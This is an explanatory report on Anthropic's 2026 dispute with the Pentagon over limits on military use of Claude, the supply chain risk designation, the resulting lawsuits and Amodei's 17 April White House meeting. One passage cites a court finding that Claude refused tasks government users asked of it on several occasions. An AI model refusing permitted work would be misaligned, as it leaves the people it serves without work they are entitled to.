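# Dario Amodei's April 2026 White House visit and Anthropic's attempt at a reset with the Trump administration

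## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon before the visit

On 17 April 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, went to the White House to meet Susie Wiles, President Donald Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported beforehand, citing an unnamed official, that Wiles wanted to ask him about Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic CEO scheduled to meet with Susie Wiles* (Washington Examiner, 2026) presented the visit as an attempt to end the company's dispute with the defence department, which Anthropic was then suing in two federal courts.

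Anthropic is a San Francisco AI developer that Amodei and others founded as a public-benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to serve some public good as well as its shareholders. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge datasets and can then answer questions, write code or, given the right tools, carry out tasks on their own. The other party to the dispute is the department that Pete Hegseth runs. Congress named it the Department of Defense in 1949, but the Trump administration and the court papers call it the "Department of War", a name that an executive order introduced in September 2025. "The Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

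The Pentagon demanded a contract term that would let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two exceptions, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

### The July 2025 contract and the "all lawful uses" term

Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together for some time before they fell out. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but her chronology rests largely on facts that neither side disputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret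 facility clearance.

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to build prototypes. When it announced the award, Anthropic said Claude was already in use on classified networks through Palantir, a software contractor that had built the model into its military products. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches.

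Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for these customers, who could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits on Pentagon systems and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

The dispute began over a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform through which the Pentagon wants to give its three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which gives one party's account, the Pentagon said in September 2025 that Claude could go onto the platform only if the company dropped its restrictions and accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. From 4 December, Amodei and Emil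 Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language. Lin, who had seen the emails, described the exchange as respectful throughout.

Hegseth then made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), he gave his acquisition chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The wording differs slightly from the "all lawful uses" of the talks with Anthropic, but the demand is the same. The memorandum also required the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One, in *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), took the order to mean that a use of AI need only meet the same legal standard as any other use of military force. But Hegseth had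 not formally withdrawn the Pentagon's older preference for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, and Defense One expected commanders to be confused about which applied.

On 12 January Hegseth announced that Pentagon networks, including classified ones, would carry Grok, the chatbot of Anthropic's competitor xAI. By then he and Amodei were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", a remark the press connected to the Anthropic talks.

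### The Maduro operation

On 3 January, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Six weeks later, two unnamed sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). The military used Claude through Palantir. According to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, Claude was on the screens of officials who were monitoring the raid through Palantir's platform.

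A senior administration official, also unnamed, told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the raid involved its software, and that the question "caused real concerns" at the Pentagon. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, confirmed on the record that the relationship with Anthropic was under review. Claude was still the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, so the review put at risk a tool the military could not readily replace there. Fox News reported in *Maduro raid questions trigger Pentagon review* that officials were already considering whether to label the company a supply chain risk.

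Accounts of the question conflict. Michael wrote in a court declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned, in a remark to a software vendor, whether the use was proper. In his memorandum justifying the designation, he said the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the end of February that the company did not object to the use.

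Judges later disagreed about how much the episode showed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show whether the executive doubted Claude's fitness for the job, the legality of the operation or something else, and no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. The D.C. Circuit took the episode more seriously. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure the model would perform when needed. It seems well established only that someone at Anthropic asked about the use of Claude and that senior people at the Pentagon took the question as a warning.

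### From the ultimatum to Trump's order

Amodei and Hegseth met in Washington on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries understandable. He also said that he had plenty of other vendors, that none of them had raised such worries, and that none would ever hold a veto over his department. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or open to tampering.

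He ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. The Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declaring Claude essential to national security and forcing the company to supply it without the restrictions.

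Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a public reply, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers and offered to help it switch to another.

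At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on his platform Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Agencies such as the Pentagon, which had the company's products built into their work, would get six months to phase them out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

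About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. As worded, the ban covered dealings unrelated to defence. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Trump's order extended the dispute from the Pentagon to civilian agencies, which had no part in the argument over weapons and surveillance. The General Services Administration pulled Claude from its shared AI service the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The State Department gave an internal instruction to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Department of Homeland Security set up firewall blocks, and the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic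 stop-work orders. On Monday 2 March, Bessent announced on X that the Treasury was terminating all use of Anthropic products. He was one of the two officials who received Amodei at the White House less than seven weeks later.

Relations worsened further that weekend. Within hours of the two posts, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon, and Amodei wrote an angry message to his staff calling much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "just straight up lies". The message leaked on 4 March. He apologised for its tone the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) and said it did not reflect his considered views.

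### The designation and the lawsuits

Hegseth's formal determination came after the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's chronology, dates it to 3 March and Anthropic's receipt of the notice to 4 March. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, a day after his department had formally found the company to be a national security risk. He sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

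A supply chain risk is the danger that someone could sabotage a product the government buys, hide something in it or otherwise manipulate it to spy on a government system or make it fail. An agency that finds such a risk can refuse to buy from the supplier and can forbid its contractors to use the supplier's products in their work for the agency. Hegseth made the finding twice, under two statutes with different wording, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and the two designations have since gone through the courts separately.

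The formal designations were narrower than Hegseth's post. Contractors had to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work but could still use it for other customers, as the D.C. Circuit judges noted in an order of 8 April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) contains the text of the order.

People called the step unprecedented because the government had reserved this tool for companies with suspected ties to foreign adversaries. When Congress passed the law containing § 4713 in 2018, it cited as examples Kaspersky, a Russian software firm with alleged links to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that, to its knowledge, no administration had ever designated anyone under § 4713, and that the only publicly known use of the wider act was against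 a Swiss company that the Kremlin had praised. Anthropic made this claim as a litigant, and it could not account for uses the government kept secret. But Boak and O'Brien also called the move unprecedented against a US company, and the appeals judges wrote in April that they had found no precedent that helped much with the questions before them.

In a memorandum on 6 March (dated 5 March in Lin's order), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by early September. Contractors had to comply too, in their current and future Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon also cancelled the July 2025 agreement. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude during what the D.C. Circuit called "a significant ongoing military conflict".

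On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review a § 4713 designation. Its petition there challenged that designation. Its suit in the federal district court in San Francisco challenged the § 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, Trump's order and the steps agencies had taken to obey it. Anthropic did not ask for its contract back in either case. It argued that the government was free to stop buying Claude, but not to brand the company a security threat for its public statements. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic estimated that contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, possibly billions, were at risk.

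In the first rulings, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. When Amodei arrived at the White House nine days later, civilian agencies could legally use Claude again but were not required to, and the Pentagon was still excluding it.

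## The White House meeting of 17 April 2026

### From access to Mythos to a meeting with Wiles

Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon cooled after the company went to court in March, Axios reported shortly before the visit in its *Scoop* on "Anthropic's peace talks". On 26 March, the day Lin suspended Trump's order, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had described some ways the two sides might still reach a deal. One involved Brad Gerstner, an adviser to Amodei whose firm, Altimeter Capital, has invested in Anthropic. Gerstner had also helped design Trump Accounts, a scheme that gives $1,000 to every newborn whose parents enrol, and Axios thought Anthropic might conceivably put money into it. Another was a compromise on the wording about military use. Much of this was speculation, and Axios' articles on the April meeting do not mention Gerstner.

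The company and the government also had a new model, Mythos, to discuss. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Several federal agencies wanted to join. Some asked the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, whether they could use Mythos, and the office replied by email that it was looking into the matter. On 13 April Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told a conference in Washington that the company was discussing the model with the administration, as The Daily Beast's *Trump’s MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* reported.

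Three days later, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that Anthropic and the White House were negotiating the terms on which agencies might get Mythos. Two unnamed sources said access could come within weeks. Parts of the intelligence community were already testing the model, as was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. An unnamed administration official said there was "progress with the White House" but none with the Pentagon. Civilian agencies were already free to deal with Anthropic, so the White House could pursue access for them without first settling the military dispute.

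It is less clear why the matter went to Wiles, the president's chief of staff. The only explanation comes from an unnamed Trump adviser, whom Axios quoted after the meeting: "This is a big problem. Everyone's complaining. There's all this drama." The adviser said Wiles would hear Amodei out, work out which complaints were nonsense and "start to plot a way forward", but did not say who had complained or who had taken the matter to her. A chief of staff can, however, mediate between departments in a way that no single department can, and by mid-April the Treasury wanted Anthropic's newest model while the Pentagon was removing its older ones.

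### The consultants with ties to Trump

Axios also reported before the meeting that Anthropic had "hired key Trumpworld consultants" and told its readers to expect a deal. It did not name the consultants, say when Anthropic had hired them or describe their work. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* placed the hiring after the D.C. Circuit's ruling of 8 April. That timing deserves little weight, because the article gave no source for it and misdescribed the ruling as a reversal of Lin's order. The appeals court had declined to suspend a separate designation.

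Of the people named in other reports, Harrison Fields best fits Axios' description. He was a deputy White House press secretary from January to August 2025 and had handled press strategy for several departments, including the Treasury. PunchUp, a newsletter related to The Daily Beast, found that he had been consulting for Anthropic since 2025. Anthropic confirmed the relationship but, according to The Daily Beast, dated it to 2024, before he joined the White House. The article does not explain the discrepancy. On either date, Anthropic had engaged him before Hegseth's ultimatum in February, so it did not hire him to repair the damage. Fields told PunchUp that he was not on Anthropic's staff and did not lobby for it. His actual work for the company has not been made public.

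Anthropic also hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) lists it among three outside firms Anthropic had hired since the start of the year. The article dates from late June and doesn't give the month of the Ballard contract, so the hiring might have come after the meeting. Since 2023, Anthropic had also paid nearly $1 million in total to Acquia Group and Continental Strategy, two firms founded by Republican lobbyists, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, though it was paying firms aligned with the Democrats as well. In February, Anthropic had put Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, on its board.

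Anthropic's lobbying disclosure for the first quarter of 2026 gives a better view of what the company was asking for. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million, up from $360,000 in the same quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The subjects included Pentagon procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", meaning a supplier's rules on how customers may use its product. The company also lobbied on that policy in connection with the annual defence bill. It reported contacts with both houses of Congress and the White House Office, but none with the Pentagon. Anthropic's lobbyists had therefore approached the White House by the end of March, before Mythos was public, although the disclosure does not show whom they spoke to or which subjects they raised.

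At least two members of that lobbying team had worked for Democrats. Fox News (2026) listed Benjamin Merkel among Anthropic staff with Republican backgrounds, but according to the disclosure, he worked for the Democratic senator Patty Murray and then as a Senate liaison in Joe Biden's White House. Another newly registered lobbyist, Justin Maturo, came from the offices of Democratic members of the House.

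The Daily Beast suggested that the thaw "may have something to do with" Fields. That is possible, but no published account credits him, Ballard or anyone else with arranging the meeting. Agencies' demand for Mythos is enough to explain why the White House wanted to talk, and hiring consultants explains at most part of how Anthropic reached Wiles.

### Who attended, and what they meant to discuss

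Advance reports said Amodei would meet Wiles. Axios later reported, citing sources briefed on the meeting, that Bessent had joined them. A person familiar with Bessent's thinking said that he wanted "to make sure everyone is on the same page", and that he accepted Anthropic was a private company but saw a role for government. The Treasury also had a direct interest, because it wanted access to Mythos and some in Washington worried that hackers with similar tools could break into the financial system. The Next Web presumed that Bessent also raised the prospect of British banks getting the model before the US government did, but it cited nobody who had been at the meeting.

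Axios named no other participants and did not report that anyone from the Pentagon attended. That would fit the agenda described to Axios by a source familiar with the negotiations. The source said that both sides had gone into the meeting trying to "wall off" the Pentagon fight from the rest of the government's dealings with Anthropic, and that the next steps would concern how other departments used Mythos.

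Just before the visit, Axios had presented it quite differently. Its article on "peace talks" called the appointment "a breakthrough" in Amodei's effort to resolve the fight with the Pentagon, and said the meeting was meant to pave the way to a deal. The Washington Examiner followed Axios's account. The official who briefed Boak and O'Brien beforehand described a much more routine meeting. The official said the administration was talking to advanced AI companies about their models and the security of software, and that the government would need a period of technical evaluation before using any new technology. Anthropic declined to comment before the meeting.

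The accounts are easier to reconcile if the prospective "deal" was about Mythos. Two of Axios' sources had said before the meeting that Anthropic and the government could soon agree to give agencies access to it. Such an agreement would have ended the civilian agencies' part of the dispute without changing the use restrictions or either designation. Still, the adviser who talked of complaints and "drama" seems to have meant the whole dispute when explaining why Wiles took it on. The source who described the wall was describing intentions before the meeting, and the participants may have discussed what they had agreed not to.

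### The two statements

The White House and Anthropic both released statements that Friday. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) had reported the White House's statement by 5:27 p.m. Washington time. Dawn's *White House hosts ‘productive’ visit with Anthropic CEO* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, included the White House's promise of talks with other companies. Fox News printed Anthropic's statement in full.

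| Subject | White House | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting itself | "introductory"; "productive and constructive" | "a productive discussion" |
| Cybersecurity | No mention | A shared priority |
| America's lead in the AI race | No mention | A shared priority |
| Safety | To balance against innovation | A shared priority; also "responsible AI" |
| Joint procedures | "shared approaches and protocols" | No mention |
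| Other AI companies | Similar discussions to follow | No mention |
| Further talks with each other | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos by name | No mention | No mention |
| The Pentagon, the lawsuits or the designations | No mention | No mention |

Safety is the only specific subject in both statements. Anthropic presented safety, cybersecurity and staying ahead in the AI race as goals it shared with the government. The White House instead spoke of a "balance between advancing innovation and ensuring safety", which implies that more of one may mean less of the other.

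It is odd that the White House statement didn't mention cybersecurity, because a White House official had given software security as a reason for the meeting that same day. The statement referred instead to "the challenges associated with scaling this technology", which Bloomberg Government took as an apparent reference to Mythos. A second Bloomberg Government report, *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), connected the meeting to the administration's search for wider access to the model. The "protocols" could then be rules for sharing Mythos with agencies or for testing it first, but the statement is too vague to tell.

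Neither side mentioned the Pentagon. They may have agreed to keep that dispute separate, but they were also in litigation, and their lawyers would have advised them to say little whatever had come up. Their silence therefore does not show whether Amodei, Wiles and Bessent discussed the designations.

The White House called the meeting "introductory". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 29 April attributed the word to both sides, but it does not appear in Anthropic's statement. The word makes little sense as a description of the relationship, since the government had used Claude since 2024 and Amodei had met Hegseth in February. It did indicate that the participants had not settled anything, and The Next Web likewise took it to mean that Wiles and Bessent were opening a channel rather than closing a deal. Trump had written in February that his administration "will not do business with them again!" The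 word suggested that the government might do so after all, because officials do not usually hold introductory meetings with a company they intend never to deal with.

The White House also promised similar discussions with "other leading AI companies", so it could present the visit as part of its ordinary contact with the industry. When Fox News asked about Anthropic's political ties, an official similarly said that the administration was working with AI developers to help secure critical software. By this account, Wiles and Bessent had made no special concession to a company that was suing the government.

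### What Trump said about it

Trump was travelling that day. Reporters questioned him after Air Force One landed, mostly about negotiations with Iran. According to the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the exchange, one reporter asked whether Anthropic had had a meeting at the White House, and Trump replied, "Who?" The reporter repeated the company's name and Trump answered, "I have no idea."

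Associated Press' *White House chief of staff meets with Anthropic CEO* quoted Trump's second reply without the first. Even with both, it is hard to be sure what he meant. He may not have known about the meeting, or he may not have wanted to discuss it. He may have misheard the name at first, though that would not explain the second answer. If he did not know, then Wiles and Bessent had not told him beforehand that they were meeting the head of a company he had personally ordered the government to drop. That would be surprising from a chief of staff, but a hurried answer beside an aircraft is weak evidence for it.

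By Tuesday 21 April he was talking about the visit as something his administration had done, and done well. Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC asked him to justify the supply chain designation, which some people thought political, when the National Security Agency (a part of the Pentagon) was reportedly using Claude. The Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the interview has Trump calling Anthropic "a group of very smart people" who "started telling our military how to operate, and we didn't want that". They tended to be "radical left, but we get along with them". He went on:

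> "we had some very good talks with them. And I think they're shaping up."

He added that the company could "be of great use" and that "we'll get along with them just fine".

Trump's tone was much milder than in February, when he had threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences, but he still objected to a supplier setting terms for the military. He did not answer the question about the National Security Agency. He also did not claim that Claude was insecure or open to sabotage, although the designation implied that it was. "Shaping up" suggests that he thought Anthropic was moving towards the government's view, but he did not say what it had done, and the company had not announced any change to its two restrictions.

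Sorkin then asked whether there would be a deal to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models. Internazionale's *Trump says Anthropic is ‘shaping up,’ open to deal with Pentagon* (2026), a Reuters report, quoted Trump's reply as "It's possible. We want the smartest people." The transcript contains only "We want the smartest people", but the transcriber probably missed the first sentence, since Washington Examiner's *Trump* (2026) also quoted the word "possible".

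In either version, Trump's answer committed him to very little. He immediately added that the government had replaced Anthropic with the "very, very smart people" of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so he did not sound in a hurry to get Claude back into the military. When Reuters asked for a response, Anthropic pointed to its statement of the previous Friday.

### No published agreement

The meeting produced no published agreement, and on 21 April Trump was still speaking of a deal with the Pentagon as a possibility. On 29 April, two unnamed sources told Axios that the White House was drafting an executive action that could give the administration a way to wind down the dispute. One of them said the aim was to "save face and bring em back in". The drafting suggests that Wiles and Amodei had not resolved the dispute on 17 April.

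Hegseth remained critical of Anthropic after the meeting. On 30 April he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

The public record of the meeting is short. The White House confirmed that it had hosted Anthropic, and the company confirmed that Amodei had met "senior administration officials". Neither statement named Wiles or Bessent. Reports that they attended rely on unnamed sources, but the reports agree, and Fox News had its own source for Wiles. The accounts of why the matter went to Wiles, why Bessent joined, and the attempt to keep the Pentagon out of it each rest on a single anonymous remark. The people who made those remarks were close to the talks and may have wanted to influence them. For example, a source who says that both sides have kept the Pentagon dispute separate is also telling the Pentagon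 that nobody is negotiating without its knowledge.

The published accounts do not establish how long the three talked, who else was in the room, whether Amodei asked for the designations to be withdrawn, or whether Wiles or Bessent offered him anything in return for access to Mythos.

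## Anthropic's position: two limits on military use and cooperation on the rest

Anthropic wrote on 27 February 2026, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, that it would support every lawful use of AI for national security except two. Amodei told CBS News that evening that the company accepted "98% or 99%" of the uses the Pentagon wanted, according to *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, though he presumably didn't mean this as an exact count.

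In Anthropic's view, the Pentagon was the one trying to change the deal. Amodei wrote on 26 February that the company's contracts with the department had never included the two uses. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in California on 9 March, goes a little further and states that the Pentagon had previously agreed to both conditions.

### Terms Anthropic had already loosened

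Anthropic's ordinary customers face much tighter rules than the military did. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of late November 2026, bars them from using Claude for any weapon's targeting or fire control, or for tracking people's movements, online activity or associations without consent. But Anthropic can agree to looser terms with a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate.

Anthropic announced its first exceptions of this kind in 2024. They let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations remained. Later terms allowed offensive cyber operations too, and Anthropic built Claude Gov to refuse less often when officials asked for help with classified documents or military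 operations. In December 2025 the company agreed to let its AI be used for missile defence and cyber defence, according to an unnamed person cited in *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*, NBC News Clone's adapted copy of an NBC News report.

In February, Amodei said the military was using Claude for work including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He also said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He offered to keep providing the models "at nominal cost", with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the Pentagon needed to switch suppliers if it decided to do so.

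Anthropic also claimed that, to the best of its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. The D.C. Circuit wrote in September that restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The two statements are compatible because the judges were describing limits that Anthropic trains into the model, while Anthropic was describing two contract terms. Claude can refuse a task that the contract allows, so the refusals the court described need not have come from either exception.

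### Weapons that choose and attack their own targets

The restriction on lethal autonomous warfare applies to weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In such a system, Claude might identify an object as a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike. The restriction does not apply to partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, which Amodei called "vital to the defense of democracy".

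Amodei's main argument was that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. A large language model samples its answer from a range of likely continuations. As Anthropic explained to the court, it can therefore give two different answers to the same question, and it sometimes states falsehoods with confidence. An intelligence analyst may notice a wrong answer from Claude, but nobody checks a fully autonomous weapon's decision before it fires. Amodei gave the examples of a civilian being killed and American troops being hit by friendly fire. Anthropic had neither trained nor tested Claude for use in such weapons, so it had no evidence that the model could operate them safely.

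This argument is about today's models, and Amodei did not oppose such weapons permanently. He thought adversaries might acquire them and the United States might then need its own. He offered to help the Pentagon develop prototypes in a sandbox, a closed testing environment. He said the Pentagon was not interested unless it could do whatever it liked from the start.

Amodei raised another concern with CBS News, one that better models would not remove. He imagined ten million drones under the control of one person or a small group. In an ordinary army, orders pass through many soldiers, who are expected to use common sense and can object. A drone fleet has no such people, and Amodei wanted a public discussion about "who is holding the button and who can say no". He therefore had two conditions for lifting the restriction, reliability and oversight. He did not say how reliable a model would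 have to be or what oversight would satisfy him, so the Pentagon could not have known from his statements when the restriction would end.

The restriction is also narrower than it may sound. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, told Scientific American that he was troubled by systems such as Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has reportedly used to generate huge lists of targets. These systems fall outside a strict definition of autonomous weapons because a human operator approves the targets before any strike, even though a machine largely selects them. Fortune (2026) noted in March that the US military was reportedly using Claude to help process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran. Anthropic's restriction permits this use as long as people make the final decision, no matter how quickly they make it.

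### Surveillance that the law allows

The other restriction is on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic accepted lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, and it did not object to the government investigating particular suspects. It worried that AI makes it practical to watch nearly everyone, using data the government can already obtain legally.

Amodei pointed out that agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He wrote that members of both parties in Congress opposed the practice and that the intelligence agencies had acknowledged it raises privacy concerns. He told CBS News that analysing such data in bulk "was just never useful before the era of AI".

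Suppose 20,000 people attend a protest, and an agency buys location records that phone apps have collected in the area. The records contain no names, but the agency can often work out who owns a phone from the addresses where it spends most nights and most weekdays. The agency then buys browsing records, which show what the owners read about politics, religion or their health. It can also compare the phones' locations over several months to see who regularly meets whom.

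If an analyst needed one working day to assemble each profile, profiling the whole crowd would take 20,000 working days, or about 80 years. The agency would have to choose a few people to look into, and it would probably want a reason for choosing them. A capable AI model could match the records for the entire crowd and keep the profiles up to date. The agency would have bought the same data under the same law, but it would have a file on the politics and friendships of everyone who attended. If the model linked a phone to the wrong member of a household, the agency would also have a false file on somebody who had stayed at home. Anthropic warned the court about errors of this kind, which AI could make on a much larger scale than human analysts.

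Amodei concluded that neither Congress nor the courts had caught up with this use of purchased data. The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, but he thought judges had not yet interpreted it to address the practice. A term allowing "all lawful uses" would not prevent it, because his complaint was that the law permits it.

He rejected the Pentagon's proposed wording for the same reason. During the February talks, he said, the Pentagon sent language that appeared to accept both exceptions but added phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". That phrase would have let the Pentagon set the exceptions aside whenever it wished.

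The two restrictions rest on different grounds, which Anthropic's lawyers tended to blur. They told the court that both reflected what the company knew about Claude's limitations. That explains the restriction on autonomous weapons well, but the one on mass surveillance only in part. Claude would make errors in surveillance, but the greater danger is that it would do the job well. Anthropic's case against mass surveillance is mostly moral and political, and its technical expertise gives it less authority there.

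### The commercial stakes

The contract at the centre of the dispute was small for a company of Anthropic's size, but its executives feared much larger losses elsewhere. *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters report in The Standard, sets out what chief financial officer Krishna Rao, head of public sector business Thiyagu Ramasamy and chief commercial officer Paul Smith told the court in March.

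| Business at risk | Estimate | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue across the whole company in 2026 | A loss of "multiple billions of dollars" | Rao |
| Revenue in 2026 from Pentagon work alone | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Rao |
| Revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | A loss of 50% to 100% | Rao |
| Annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | A loss of more than $150 million | Ramasamy |
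| Annual recurring revenue expected from the public sector in 2026 | More than $500 million, some or all of which could disappear | Ramasamy |
| Future sales through a partner that chose a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project | More than $100 million | Smith |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | Smith |

Annual recurring revenue is the income a company expects each year from continuing contracts. Several of these figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. Most are forecasts by executives who needed to persuade a judge that the harm was serious and urgent. The losses on signed contracts were far smaller. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut its spending from $10 million to $5 million. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it.

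The estimate of billions is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had told CBS News ten days earlier, that the effect of the designation would be "fairly small" and that "we're gonna be fine". The difference is partly because Amodei was talking about the designation's narrow legal scope, while Rao was estimating what would happen if customers took Hegseth's broader threat at face value. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that the threat, read literally, would even have stopped a vital supplier from selling Anthropic chips. Amodei was also trying to keep customers from leaving, whereas Rao had to explain to a judge what would happen if they left.

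Fortune (2026) reported on 5 March that investors disagreed about Amodei's hard line and about how much damage the dispute could do. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side. The investment firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were contacting other shareholders to look for a solution. Rao warned the court that lower investor confidence would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise the money it needs to operate.

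These stakes do not prove that Anthropic acted on principle, since the company itself called its reputation for safety critical to its growth. Still, it refused to drop the two restrictions in February, though doing so would have avoided the losses in the table.

### What Anthropic wanted from the White House

No published account records what Amodei asked for on 17 April. Anthropic's aims have to be inferred from its court filings and public statements.

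Anthropic clearly wanted to get rid of the designations. In the California case, it asked Lin to remove the designation before her and make agencies withdraw their related directives, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. By the time of the visit, only the other designation was still in force. The White House could in principle press Hegseth to withdraw both, which would be quicker than waiting for two courts. Speed mattered because, according to Anthropic, it could not recover its economic losses from the government even if it won.

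The White House could also help Anthropic with civilian business. Judge Lin could block Trump's order, but she could not make the Treasury or the State Department buy Claude. Officials who had seen the president denounce the company would want some sign that they could safely deal with it again. Amodei had said on 27 February that he was still willing to supply every branch of government, including the civilian agencies, as long as the two restrictions stayed in place.

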